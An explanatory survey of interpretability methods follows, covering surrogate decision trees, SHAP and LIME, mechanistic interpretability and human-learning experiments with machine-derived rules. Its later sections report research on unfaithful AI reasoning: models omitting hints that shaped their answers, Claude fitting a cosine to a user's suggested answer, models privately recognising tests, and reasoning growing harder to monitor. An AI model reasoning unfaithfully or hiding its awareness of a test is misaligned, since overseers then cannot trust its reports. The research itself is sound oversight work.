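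In Pong, VIPER and DAGGER both produced trees that always won 21–0, but VIPER's had 769 nodes and DAGGER's had 7,967. Both trees are too large for a person to play from memory. They received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, not the image on the screen. VIPER needed only 127 nodes for a score of 20, so the last point took more than 600 additional nodes.

Tree size varied widely across the other tasks. A tree with three nodes, meaning a single question with two answers, was enough to keep a pole upright while moving the cart to the right. The tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and earned about 4% less reward than the network.

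A tree can also fail where the original network does not. In a simplified Pong against a wall, a 31-node tree got the highest possible score in 50 test games. Bastani and colleagues then used a computer to check every possible start above a minimum ball speed, and found one near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swung back and forth and missed the ball. The original network did not fail there, though it may have other faults that can't be checked for. The researchers found the bad branch, added one question to the tree, and proved in under five seconds that the repaired version never loses.

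*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that the policy VIPER extracts performs poorly if no small tree comes close to the original model. Even if a good small tree exists, VIPER may miss it because it builds its trees one question at a time. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), its trees do not achieve the best possible balance between size and performance.

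### Finding new features and formulas

The surrogates described so far use the same input features as the model. This works for features like age and cholesterol, but a short decision tree that splits on individual pixels would be useless, and a law of physics may look complicated until someone combines its quantities in the right way. Some researchers therefore use a complex model to find a new feature or formula.

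Symbolic regression is a computer search for a formula that fits a table of numbers. In *AI Feynman* (2020), the physicists Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark used a neural network to make the search easier. Newton's formula for the force between two bodies has nine inputs, counting the gravitational constant, two masses and six coordinates. The program first trains a network to predict the force, then moves both bodies by the same amount and checks whether the network's output changes. If it doesn't, only the distances between the bodies along each axis matter, so the program can replace the six coordinates with three differences, which makes the search much shorter.

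The program recovered all 100 formulas in a test set taken from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while earlier software recovered 71. On a harder set, it raised the success rate from 15% to 90%. But the researchers had generated the data from short formulas, so they knew that a short formula existed in every case. The same kind of search found only wrong formulas when applied to the planet network of Vafa and colleagues, which had not learned Newton's law.

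In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan looked for new features in defendants' police photographs. They trained a network to predict whom North Carolina judges would jail based on these photographs. The photograph alone accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in the judges' decisions.

To find out which features the network was using, the researchers generated artificial faces and gradually altered each one until the predicted chance of jail was much higher or lower. They showed people the resulting pairs and asked what differed. People first said that one face looked better groomed. The researchers then removed the effect of grooming and repeated the procedure, and people noticed that one face was fuller, or "heavier". When other people rated the real photographs for these two features, defendants who looked well-groomed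 or heavy-faced were less likely to go to jail, even after the researchers accounted for features such as race and age.

This test on real photographs matters because people can find a pattern in almost any pair of faces. The two features are easy to remember, but they describe how judges already decide. A judge who adopted them as a policy would jail people for being badly groomed, so the features are mainly useful for warning judges about a possible bias.

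Binz and colleagues used a strong predictor to improve a readable theory of how people choose. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), they trained a language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In one experiment, people saw experts' ratings of two products and judged which was better. Another language model produced the hypothesis that people choose the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert.

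This theory got some choices wrong, but people are partly random, so a wrong prediction doesn't necessarily mean the theory is flawed. The researchers therefore looked at choices that the large model got right and the theory got wrong, since those must have been predictable. In these cases, people had followed a reliable expert even though the other product had more positive ratings. In the revised theory, people weigh the expert's opinion and the ratings together, and this version fitted the choices about as well as the large model.

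Language models can also write the theories as short computer programs. *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro et al., 2025) used this approach on data from humans, rats and fruit flies that learned which option gives a reward. A language model proposes programs, a computer scores how well each predicts the choices, and the language model then modifies the best ones. For all three species, the best programs predicted behaviour better than the best models that scientists had written. This method fits programs directly to behaviour, so it needs no opaque predictor to imitate. Such a program may be readable but still too long for a person to run in their head.

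### When there are too many rules

Ordinary surrogates have the same problem. Adilova and colleagues trained a random forest of 50 trees on applications for home-equity loans, and the surrogate they fitted to it had 384 rules with 3,019 conditions. Each rule is easy to read, but nobody could learn them all. Even far smaller trees can be hard to follow. The graduate students who tested the diabetes trees of Bastani and colleagues all had some background in machine learning or data science, but they found it hard to reason about more than 32 end points.

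Adilova and colleagues shorten such a set by merging similar rules. For example, one rule might accept incomes of 20,000 to 30,000 euros with debts below 5,000, and another incomes of 30,000 to 40,000 with debts below 8,000. The merged rule accepts incomes of 20,000 to 40,000 with debts below 8,000. It therefore also accepts people whom neither original rule covered, such as someone with an income of 25,000 and debts of 7,000. Another rule in the set may refuse these people. The user decides how many such contradictions to allow.

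| Rules | Conditions | Agreement with the 384 rules |
|---|---|---|
| 384 | 3,019 | 100% |
| 313 | 2,195 | 95% |
| 234 | 1,497 | 83% |
| 158 | 941 | 73% |

The shortest version is still far too long to memorise, and it gives a different answer from the full set for about one applicant in four. It may match the forest even less often, because it approximates the full set, which is itself an approximation of the forest.

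Merging worked better for a decision tree that classifies recordings of unborn babies' heartbeats as healthy, suspect or pathological. It cut the number of rules from 109 to 54, with 90% agreement. In a slightly longer version, one rule with a single condition correctly described 881 of the 1,700 recordings. Most of the other rules covered the remaining, less typical recordings.

### Leaving the hard cases to the complex model

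If a few rules can handle most cases, they may not need to cover the rest. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (Wang and Lin, 2019) combines a short list of rules with an opaque model, which makes the prediction only when no rule applies. The program that chooses the rules balances the accuracy of the whole system, the length of the rules, and the share of cases they handle.

Researchers used a survey of young people's exposure to violence to predict who would commit an offence. Two rules, with seven conditions in total, handled 80% of cases. The rules and the opaque model together were 90.6% accurate, compared with 90.4% for the opaque model alone, a difference of about two people in a test set of roughly 800. When the researchers extended the rules to more cases, accuracy fell quickly.

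In census data, two rules handled 71.6% of people. The rules and an opaque model together predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year with 85.0% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for the opaque model alone. One of the rules predicts a lower income for anyone aged 41 or under who is not married, has no capital gains and works less than 40 hours a week. Both rules predict only lower incomes, so every prediction of a high income comes from the opaque model. On two other datasets, about shopping coupons and police searches, accuracy fell steadily as the rules were applied to more cases.

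The rules in a hybrid make decisions themselves, so they are not a surrogate. If Ana's bank used such a system and refused her under a rule, the clerk could tell her the actual reason. If no rule applied, the clerk could explain the refusal no better than before. A medic without a computer could use the rules for most patients and refer the rest, provided that the rules also specify what to do and that referral is possible.

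## Can explanations, internal inspection or the model's own account reveal the rule?

A surrogate imitates a network's outputs, so it may use different features from the network. The analysts at Ana's bank might prefer to study the network directly, either by explaining its outputs one applicant at a time or by examining the calculations inside it. If the network can write, they could also ask it for its reasons. Each of these methods can produce a convincing but wrong account, so the analysts also need ways to check the accounts they get.

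### Explaining one refusal

LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin in 2016, fits a small surrogate around a single case. To explain Ana's refusal, a program makes many altered copies of her application and runs the network on each. It then fits a short weighted sum to the outputs, giving more importance to the copies most like the original, and presents the weights of this sum as the explanation.

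These explanations depend on how much the copies differ from Ana. Suppose the network's risk estimate falls as income rises to 30,000 euros and stays flat above that, and Ana earns 29,000. Income seems to matter a great deal if the copies have incomes between 28,000 and 30,000, but very little if their incomes range up to 60,000.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, adapts a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a group's earnings among its members. It divides up the difference between the model's output for one person and its output for a baseline. The baseline is usually an average over many people, but a single typical applicant makes the calculation easier to follow. Suppose this applicant has low debts and a long credit history, while Ana has high debts and a short history. Two possible networks give these risks of default:

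| Debts | Credit history | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Long | 5% | 5% |
| High | Long | 10% | 20% |
| Low | Short | 15% | 25% |
| High | Short | 40% | 40% |

SHAP starts from the typical applicant, switches to Ana's features one at a time in every possible order, and averages the effects. In network A, high debts add 5 points if they come first and 25 if they come second. A short history adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second. The SHAP values are therefore

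debts: (5 + 25) / 2 = 15 points

history: (10 + 30) / 2 = 20 points

Debts and history together make up the 35 points between 5% and 40%. In network B, debts add 15 points and history adds 20, whichever is added first, so Ana would receive the same explanation as from network A. But if the bank accepts anyone with a risk of 20% or less and Ana paid off her debts, it would accept her using network A, which would put her risk at 15%, and refuse her using network B, which would put it at 25%.

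The explanation also depends on the baseline. If the bank compared Ana with someone who also had high debts, network A's explanation would assign zero points to her debts and all 30 remaining points to her short history.

A counterfactual explanation addresses Ana's question more directly. A program searches for the smallest change to her application that would reverse the decision, and might report that network A would have accepted her with low debts. Anyone with access to the network can confirm this by running it once. But network A would also have accepted her with high debts and a long history. Both explanations are correct, and which one Ana receives depends on how the program measures the size of a change.

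### Why a pile of explanations is not a rule

The small network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 has only four cases, so someone could collect a SHAP explanation for each. If the four cases are equally common, the average output is 0.5. Knowing one input leaves the expected output at 0.5, and knowing both moves it to 0 or 1. SHAP splits this change equally between the inputs, so each gets +0.25 when the output is 1 and −0.25 when it is 0.

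These four explanations contain the same information as the table of outputs, so a reader would still have to notice the pattern. Averaging the sizes of the scores shows that both inputs matter equally, but not how they combine. For a large model, nobody can collect all the explanations. Each counterfactual explanation likewise shows only one point on the boundary where refusals turn into acceptances.

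Different methods can also produce conflicting explanations of the same prediction. In 2022 Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP and several other methods and found that they often identified different features as most important. The data scientists they interviewed had encountered this problem at work and had no principled way to resolve it.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some of these problems affect a whole class of methods. A feature attribution method gives each feature a score for its part in one prediction. Such a method is complete if

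sum of the scores = output for this case − average output for the baseline

An attribution method is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties.

A model with one feature shows the problem with completeness. Suppose a network estimates risk only from the number of credit cards a person has, and its average estimate is 10%. Ana has three cards and an estimated risk of 10%, so completeness requires the feature's score to be 10 − 10 = 0. The score would be 0 whether the network estimates 4% for two cards and 16% for four, the reverse, or 10% for any number. It compares Ana with the average applicant, so she can't use it to work out what would happen if she cancelled a card.

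Bilodeau and colleagues proved a theorem that no way of reading complete and linear scores is guaranteed to beat guessing when deciding between two possibilities, such as whether the risk rises or falls with another card. Their measure is the probability of a correct answer when the risk rises plus the probability of a correct answer when it falls, each for the least favourable model. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 and always answering "rises" gives 1 + 0, so both total 1, and no way of reading the scores can guarantee more. The proof requires a family of models flexible enough to bend in many places, a condition that most neural networks meet but linear models do not.

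The theorem covers the worst case and does not show that SHAP misleads people about every real network, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. They cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded from near-zero SHAP-style values that an entry requirement had no effect on the trial's survival results. That does not follow from the values. They recommend choosing a precise question, changing the feature, and running the model many times. For Ana's credit cards, a few runs would be enough.

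*Sum-of-Parts* (2023), a later paper, proves that separate scores can fail even for very simple functions if they involve one group of correlated features, and that scores for groups of features can succeed. For network A, for instance, the group scores could be 5 points for debts alone, 10 for history alone and 20 for having both. For network B, they would be 15, 20 and 0, so Ana could now tell the networks apart. Thirty features form more than a billion possible groups, though, so someone has to choose a few. The paper proposes networks that learn their groups during training, which is more useful to a bank building a new model than to one that wants to understand its old one.

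An explanation of a single prediction can therefore correctly describe part of a rule, such as what would happen to Ana if she paid off her debts. The analysts can check that part by making the change in the input and running the network.

### A network that adds on a clock

Researchers have worked out almost completely how at least one trained network computes its outputs. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to add whole numbers from 0 to 112. The count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 = 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers.

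The network turned out to represent each number by the positions of several clock hands. An ordinary hour hand on this clock would move 1/113 of a turn per hour. The network used five faster hands, which move 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as far. If k is one of these five numbers, the hand moves through the angle w = 2πk/113 for each hour. The calculation has four steps:

1. Convert a and b into coordinates on the circle, cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
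2. Combine these to find where the hand points for the sum, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb) and a similar formula for the sine.
3. For each possible answer c, calculate cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 when c is correct.
4. Add up the results for the five hands and choose the answer with the highest total.

With only one hand, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. If c is wrong by 8, the first hand is off by 14 × 8 = 112 steps, one step short of a full turn, and scores 0.998. But the second hand then points almost the opposite way. If all five hands count equally, this wrong answer totals about 1.4, while the right answer totals 5.

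The researchers found the hands by noticing regular waves in the weights and in the activity of the units. They tested their account by changing the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. When they replaced 433 of the 512 units in the middle layer with simple formulas based on their account, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change.

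Internal inspection also showed that the parts of the network that do the trigonometry began forming long before its test accuracy rose. After about 1,400 passes through the training data, the network had memorised its examples but still failed on other pairs. Those parts formed gradually from then on, but test accuracy stayed low until around the 10,000th pass and then rose to nearly 100%.

In this case, people knew the decision rule before they opened the network. They discovered the mechanism, which would be a bad policy for a person, who can add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led networks to follow the same rule through different mechanisms. One simpler kind of network used about half as many frequencies as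 there are numbers on the clock, which would be 56 here.

### Reading larger models

Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain one small network, and thought that larger ones would require automated methods. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic used such methods on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. They trained a second network to reproduce the model's internal activity from simpler components, called features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. They could then diagram the features that contributed to a given answer.

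One prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and severe pain in the upper abdomen, and asked which other symptom a doctor should check for. Claude answered "visual disturbances". In the diagram, the features for pregnancy and blood pressure activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication that the prompt did not name. The pre-eclampsia features then activated features for the condition's symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts.

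This is good evidence for one step in one answer, but it doesn't show which symptom the model would suggest for the next patient. In a harder case about heart disease, the researchers could not tell from the diagram whether the model was weighing one diagnosis against another. They also acknowledge that they published their successes and found no satisfactory description in many other cases.

A diagram covers a single prompt, whereas the weights are the same for every prompt, so reading them could in principle reveal a general rule. But a network has to pass information about many features through a limited number of channels, so a large weight may connect two features that never occur together in real text. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, study such connections, which are irrelevant to the model's performance or even harm it.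 Someone who treated every weight as meaningful would find rules that the model never uses. Their model has a single layer, so they can measure what each weight does to the outputs. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Anthropic team had already seen many connections that went unused across millions of pieces of text.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, is much more hopeful about larger networks. The evidence includes a famous unit in an image classifier that responded to both cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers had taken it as a sign that networks pack unrelated things into a single unit. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the unit responds to a V shape found in both.

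Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that about 90% of units in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job when active in a given direction. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started could interpret only about 1.7% of the units in a language model. The new percentages are preliminary and depend on what counts as a single job. For example, one unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself". Cammarata counts such growth as one job with offshoots, but a stricter judge might count two.

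Critics quoted in the same *Media Monitor* summary were unconvinced. Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. The 90% and 0.01% figures can both be right, because the first counts single units, while the decision rule depends on how those units combine.

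A description of a unit is better tested by using it to predict what the unit will do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that units are predictable in this way as well as easy to describe. Even partial knowledge of what units do can be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose units by what activates them and used them to detect harmful text. The units generally did better than a keyword search but usually not as well as a classifier trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviour that someone had deliberately trained into a model.

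### Translating activity into words

Another approach is to skip the mechanism and ask what information the network holds at a given moment. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the language model under study. The first learns to turn a list of internal activity values into a short text. The second receives only this text and tries to recover the original values. Training rewards the pair for reducing

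error = distance between the original values and the recovered ones

The second copy can't recover anything important that the text leaves out, so the texts should become more informative. They did in all three Claude models the researchers tested. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the translations showed that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test without saying so in its answer. The researchers supported these findings with other methods.

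They needed to, because training rewards recovering the values and does not directly reward truth. A text could contain an invented detail that happens to help the second copy, or omit a fact that hardly affects the error. Even a perfect translation would describe only the information present at one moment. It might show that the bank's model had registered Ana's nationality, but the analysts would have to change her nationality and run the model again to find out whether it affected the decision.

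Simpler tools translate activity into single words. The J-lens estimates how activity in a middle layer tends to affect the output, and uses this to list the concepts the layer represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that discards some of the noisiest estimates and finds the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably.

Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translation into text is proving easier. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, but its team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Researchers reading a large network have so far found parts of its rule and lists of what it represents, but they have not been able to combine these into a rule that predicts its outputs in general.

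### Asking the model how it did it

A language model's explanation of its answer can be clear without describing how the model computed it. Anthropic's researchers checked one such explanation by giving Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59. Inside the model, one path estimated that the result was near 92, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ended in 5. Together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

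The researchers suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Its explanations resemble those in its training texts, most of which describe the schoolbook method. Nothing in training required the model's explanations to match its calculations.

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning does not always match the calculation that produces the answer. The Anthropic team found one case in which it did match, when Claude worked out the square root of 0.64. In another case, the prompt asked Claude to multiply the cosine of 23,423, which it could not calculate, by 5. The prompt also included an answer of 4 that the user claimed to have found by hand. Claude gave the cosine as 0.8, the value that produces 4 when multiplied by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the cosine Claude gave changed to fit it.

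### How often the written reasons omit the real one

Researchers can measure, without looking inside a model, how often its own account leaves out something that influenced its answer. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours one of the options. If a model switched to the suggested option, it had probably used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

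At these rates, a reader learns little when the reasoning does not mention a hint. Suppose a hint decides 20 out of 100 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 5 of those 20. The other 95 answers don't mention the hint, but it decided 15 of them. When the hint isn't mentioned, the reader's estimate of the chance that it decided the answer therefore falls only from 20% to about 16%.

The rates vary with the model and the task. *Lie to Me* (2026) discusses a study in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged hints much more often than ordinary language models did, though the study used only one kind of hint. The reasoning a model writes first can also differ from the answer it then shows to the user, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this divergence in models with public weights. If a bank keeps only the final answers, its auditors may miss a reason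 that the model gave in its reasoning.

Written reasoning can still be informative. The evaluator METR argued in 2025 that the simple hints in these experiments are a special case, because a model can use them without writing anything down. If a task is too hard to do without intermediate steps, the model has to write them down, and a reader can follow them.

This defence weakens as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These comparisons suggest that more of the reasoning now happens where a reader of the text can't see it, though they don't measure what share of hints the newest models mention.

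### Testing what a model says about itself

*Lie to Me* describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes, or rephrased it. If researchers insert a serious mistake into one step and the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on that step. But the model might also have corrected the mistake, so researchers have to read what it writes next.

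Other tests check for contradictions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examines pairs of questions that cannot both have the same answer, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether it is shorter. Some models answer "yes" to both and give a different argument each time, which suggests something other than the arguments determined the answer. Models that reason at length do this less, but still do it sometimes. This test needs no planted hint, so it can reveal problems in ordinary use.

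If the bank used a language model to assess applicants, the analysts could ask it for a general rule and test its answer like any other surrogate. Suppose it answers that it refuses people whose debts exceed half their yearly income. The analysts can measure how often this rule matches the model's decisions on new applications, then vary the debts in some of them to see whether the decisions change at that threshold.

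A rule that passes may still describe the model's calculations incorrectly. Claude's account of how it added 36 + 59 was false, but a person who follows it will add correctly. Imitating the real mechanism would require a good way to estimate that the sum is near 92.

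## Do people decide better with a rule taken from a model?

A rule can match a model's outputs and still be useless to the person who has to apply it, because they may not be able to remember it or may not believe it. To find out whether a rule helps people act better, researchers have to give it to some people and not to others. Several teams have done this, and the results range from clear gains to harm.

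### Michie's test

The idea behind these experiments comes from Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) traces it to 1982, when Michie argued that the brain's limited capacity for storage and calculation restricts human comprehension to a "human window". A rule falls outside this window if it is too long to remember, such as one with a thousand conditions, or if it takes too long to work out, as even a short formula can. In the same year, Kopec used chess endgames to study what happens when people receive machine-made advice that falls outside the window, and also discussed real accidents such as the meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

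In 1988 Michie divided learning programs into three classes. A weak learner only improves its own performance. A strong learner must also state what it has learned in a form that people can understand, and an ultra-strong learner must teach people well enough that they perform better themselves. Even a very accurate neural network is a weak learner if nobody can get a rule out of it. A program can use any calculation internally and still count as ultra-strong, provided that what it communicates fits the human window.

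People also improve through practice, so a fair test needs a group that learns alone. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, use this measure:

effect of an explanation = mean score of people taught with it − mean score of people who studied the examples alone

Both groups are scored on new cases. Suppose both start at 55%, and after training the taught group scores 70% and the self-taught group 62%. The effect is the difference between the groups, 8 points, whereas comparing the taught group's scores before and after the lesson would give 15. If the difference between the groups is negative, the explanation was harmful.

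### A tip chosen for its effect on the result

Good working rules are often short but hard to discover alone. Experienced hospital doctors, for example, have learned to order laboratory tests as early as possible, which prevents delays. A beginner may miss this connection because many other things also affect how long patients wait. *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021) presents an algorithm designed to find such rules in records of people's work.

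The experiment used a computer game in which the player manages a kitchen with a chef, a sous-chef and a server. The staff have to chop, cook and plate four burgers in as few time steps as possible. The chef cooks a burger in 4 steps, the sous-chef in 8 and the server in 12, but plating a burger takes the server 1 step and the chef 6. Players learn these times only by assigning the jobs. They often have to choose between giving someone a job that person does slowly and leaving them idle until a better one comes up.

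In the easier version, players had all three workers for three rounds, and the best possible time was 20 steps. In the harder version, the chef left after two rounds, and players played four more rounds with the other two workers. The best possible time was 34 steps.

The algorithm found a tip for each version in five steps:

1. Record the moves of people who play without tips (183 in the easier version and 172 in the harder one).
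2. Train a neural network to play well by reinforcement learning.
3. Estimate the value of each action. Each time step costs one point, so the value is minus the number of steps still needed if the player then does as well as the network.
4. For each possible tip, go through the moves of the weakest quarter of players and calculate how much they would have gained by following it.
5. Choose the tip with the largest total gain.

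The total in step 4 is

gain from a tip = sum of (value of the tip's action − value of the player's action)

over all the moves that the tip would change. For example, suppose a player leaves the server idle and then needs at least 20 more steps, but 17 would have been enough if the server had started cooking. That move adds 3 to the total for a tip about letting the server cook. Moves that people already get right add nothing. VIPER also gives more weight to decisions that matter, but its aim is to copy a network, whereas this algorithm looks for the most costly difference between the network and the people.

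The calculation assumes that players with a tip get into much the same situations as players without one. This can't be exactly true, since a tip changes what happens next, but the researchers saw no large change in practice. They also had to keep the tips very short, because players in early trials could not carry out several tips combined, even when the combination was part of the best strategy.

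In the main phases, 1,317 new people played the easier version and 1,011 played the harder one. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. One group received no tip, and another received the algorithm's tip. A third received the tip that earlier players had voted for most, with about 28% of the vote in each version. The fourth received a tip from a simpler algorithm based on imitation, which favoured the actions the best strategy uses most often, even if those actions matter little.

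In the easier version, the algorithm's tip was "Chef should never plate". In the last round, 35% of the players who saw this tip achieved the best possible time, compared with 24% of those without a tip and at most 29% in the other groups. Players who saw the algorithm's tip averaged 22.5 or 23.0 steps (the paper gives both figures), compared with 23.9 for those without a tip. The difference in how many people played perfectly was much larger in the harder version.

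| Tip in the harder version | How it was chosen | Average steps in the last round | Players who needed only 34 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37.8 | Under 1% |
| "Server should cook twice" | Expected gain | 37.1 | 19% |
| "Server should cook once" | Vote by earlier players | 37.6 | Under 1% |
| "Sous-chef should plate twice" | Imitation | 38.4 | Under 1% |

The average improved by only 0.7 steps, and nearly all of that came from the players who reached 34. If 19% needed 34 steps and the whole group averaged 37.1, the other 81% averaged about 37.9, no better than the players without a tip. This comparison slightly understates the tip's benefit, because it leaves out the best players in only one group. Still, the tip seems to have helped a minority a great deal and most players hardly at all.

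### Why the tip worked and why players resisted it

Cooking takes the most time. If the sous-chef cooks all four burgers, the cooking alone takes 4 × 8 = 32 steps. If both workers cook two burgers each at the same time, it takes 24 steps, and the sous-chef also has time to chop and plate. According to Bastani and colleagues, players can finish in 34 steps only if the server cooks exactly two burgers. The earlier players' most popular tip was in the right direction but did not go far enough.

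The imitation-based tip also correctly described the best strategy, in which the sous-chef plates two burgers. But plating comes at the end of the game, when it is too late to save much time, and the tip did not help with the cooking. Players who received it took about half a step longer than players with no tip. A high-fidelity surrogate could have the same fault if people can remember only one or two of its rules and those rules concern decisions that hardly matter.

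Many players disliked the better tip. They had just spent two rounds learning to keep the server, who was the slowest cook, from cooking. One player wrote afterwards that they "ignored the tip at first" but then used it and finished faster. Others tried it, did worse because they had not adjusted the rest of their plan, and gave it up. The share of players who followed it more than doubled over the four rounds but stayed below the share who followed "Server should cook once". Players without any tip let the server cook once about as often as those who had received that advice, so it mostly recommended what they would have done anyway.

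The players with the better tip also came to follow other parts of the best strategy that they hadn't been told about, such as having the server chop only once. The researchers take this as evidence that people combined the tip with their own experience. Some of the change may be a side effect of the tip, since a server who cooks two burgers has less time to chop.

### Rules that made people worse

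In inductive logic programming, a computer learns if-then rules from examples and background concepts. The resulting program is already a set of rules, so there is no need to extract a surrogate from it. In 2018, Muggleton and colleagues gave the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning by showing that people classified new examples better after studying rules learned this way.

In 2020, Ai and colleagues asked whether such rules can also do harm. The computer learned to win at noughts and crosses. In three trials with the ordinary game, its explanations had no consistent effect, partly because many adults already played well. The researchers therefore disguised the game as a contest for nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. These winning sets exactly match the lines in noughts and crosses, but few people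 notice.

The rules use the idea of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty. The computer learned a separate rule for each distance from victory:

- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two moves, make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent none. The opponent can block only one of them.
- To win in three moves, make a move that gives you exactly one pair, so that your opponent has to block it, and that leaves you able to win in two moves after the block.

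Participants learned what a pair is, answered 15 test questions, practised on nine positions with the correct answers, and then took a second test. Half of them also saw the rules, in words and pictures, during practice. The main analysis covers 58 people recruited online, 29 in each group, whose first scores were close to the average.

Compared with those who had learned alone, the people who had seen the rule did better on positions that take two moves to win and worse on positions that take three. The rule for winning in one move made no difference.

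The researchers explain this pattern with a "cognitive window" that has two limits. One concerns learning. They picture a learner as searching through all the rules that could be true, so a longer program means a larger search. In their model, each line of a program follows one of m patterns and has up to j conditions, built from p basic concepts. The number of possible programs with n lines is

(m × p^(j+1))^n

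Here m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so there are 4 × 2³ = 32 possible lines. That gives 1,024 programs with two lines, about a million with four, and about 34 billion with seven, the length of the full rule for winning in three moves. The researchers estimated from participants' written descriptions of their strategies that people recruited online could manage two lines and university students could manage four. People who try to learn seven lines may remember only some of them, and following part of a rule can be worse than having no rule.

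The other limit is that a rule helps only if following it takes less mental work than solving the problem directly. The two-move rule saves work because counting pairs is easier than imagining every possible reply. The one-move rule saves none, because a player has to look for the winning move with or without it.

The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit. After correction for testing three kinds of position, the harm remains statistically significant (uncorrected p = 0.005) but the benefit does not (uncorrected p = 0.028). The limits of two and four lines come from the same experiments they are meant to explain, so other experiments would have to confirm them.

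People may be able to learn a long rule if they learn it in parts. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught people with no programming background to sort objects by weight with a balance scale. An efficient method is to sort small groups and then merge them. People who learned to merge two sorted rows before learning to sort did better than those who learned in the opposite order, and some rediscovered the efficient method on their own. Explanations from a machine-learned program helped them improve their strategies further.

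### Explanations that AI judges preferred

In the game and sorting studies, researchers had to turn the learned program into plain language by hand. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to automate this step with language models. Some models described what each part of a learned program does, and two others used these descriptions to write explanations for beginners. The same two models and a third then graded the results.

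The lesson was how to find a fault with as few tests as possible. Suppose that one of eight parts in an electrical circuit is broken. The best test is one that leaves four suspects whether it succeeds or fails. The researchers scored each choice by the information it provides:

information = −q·log₂(q) − (1 − q)·log₂(1 − q)

where q is the share of suspects on one side of the split. A four-four split gives 1 bit, a two-six split 0.81 and a one-seven split 0.54. After the lessons, participants chose tests for circuits, for blocked water pipes and for finding a number in an ordered list, all of which reward the same strategy.

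The AI judges rated the automated explanations higher than the handwritten ones from earlier studies, including those for the island game, which they found lacking in context and depth. When the researchers checked the best-rated quarter by hand, they noticed that the judges had also given high ratings to some explanations that made the serious error of ignoring the circuit's structure.

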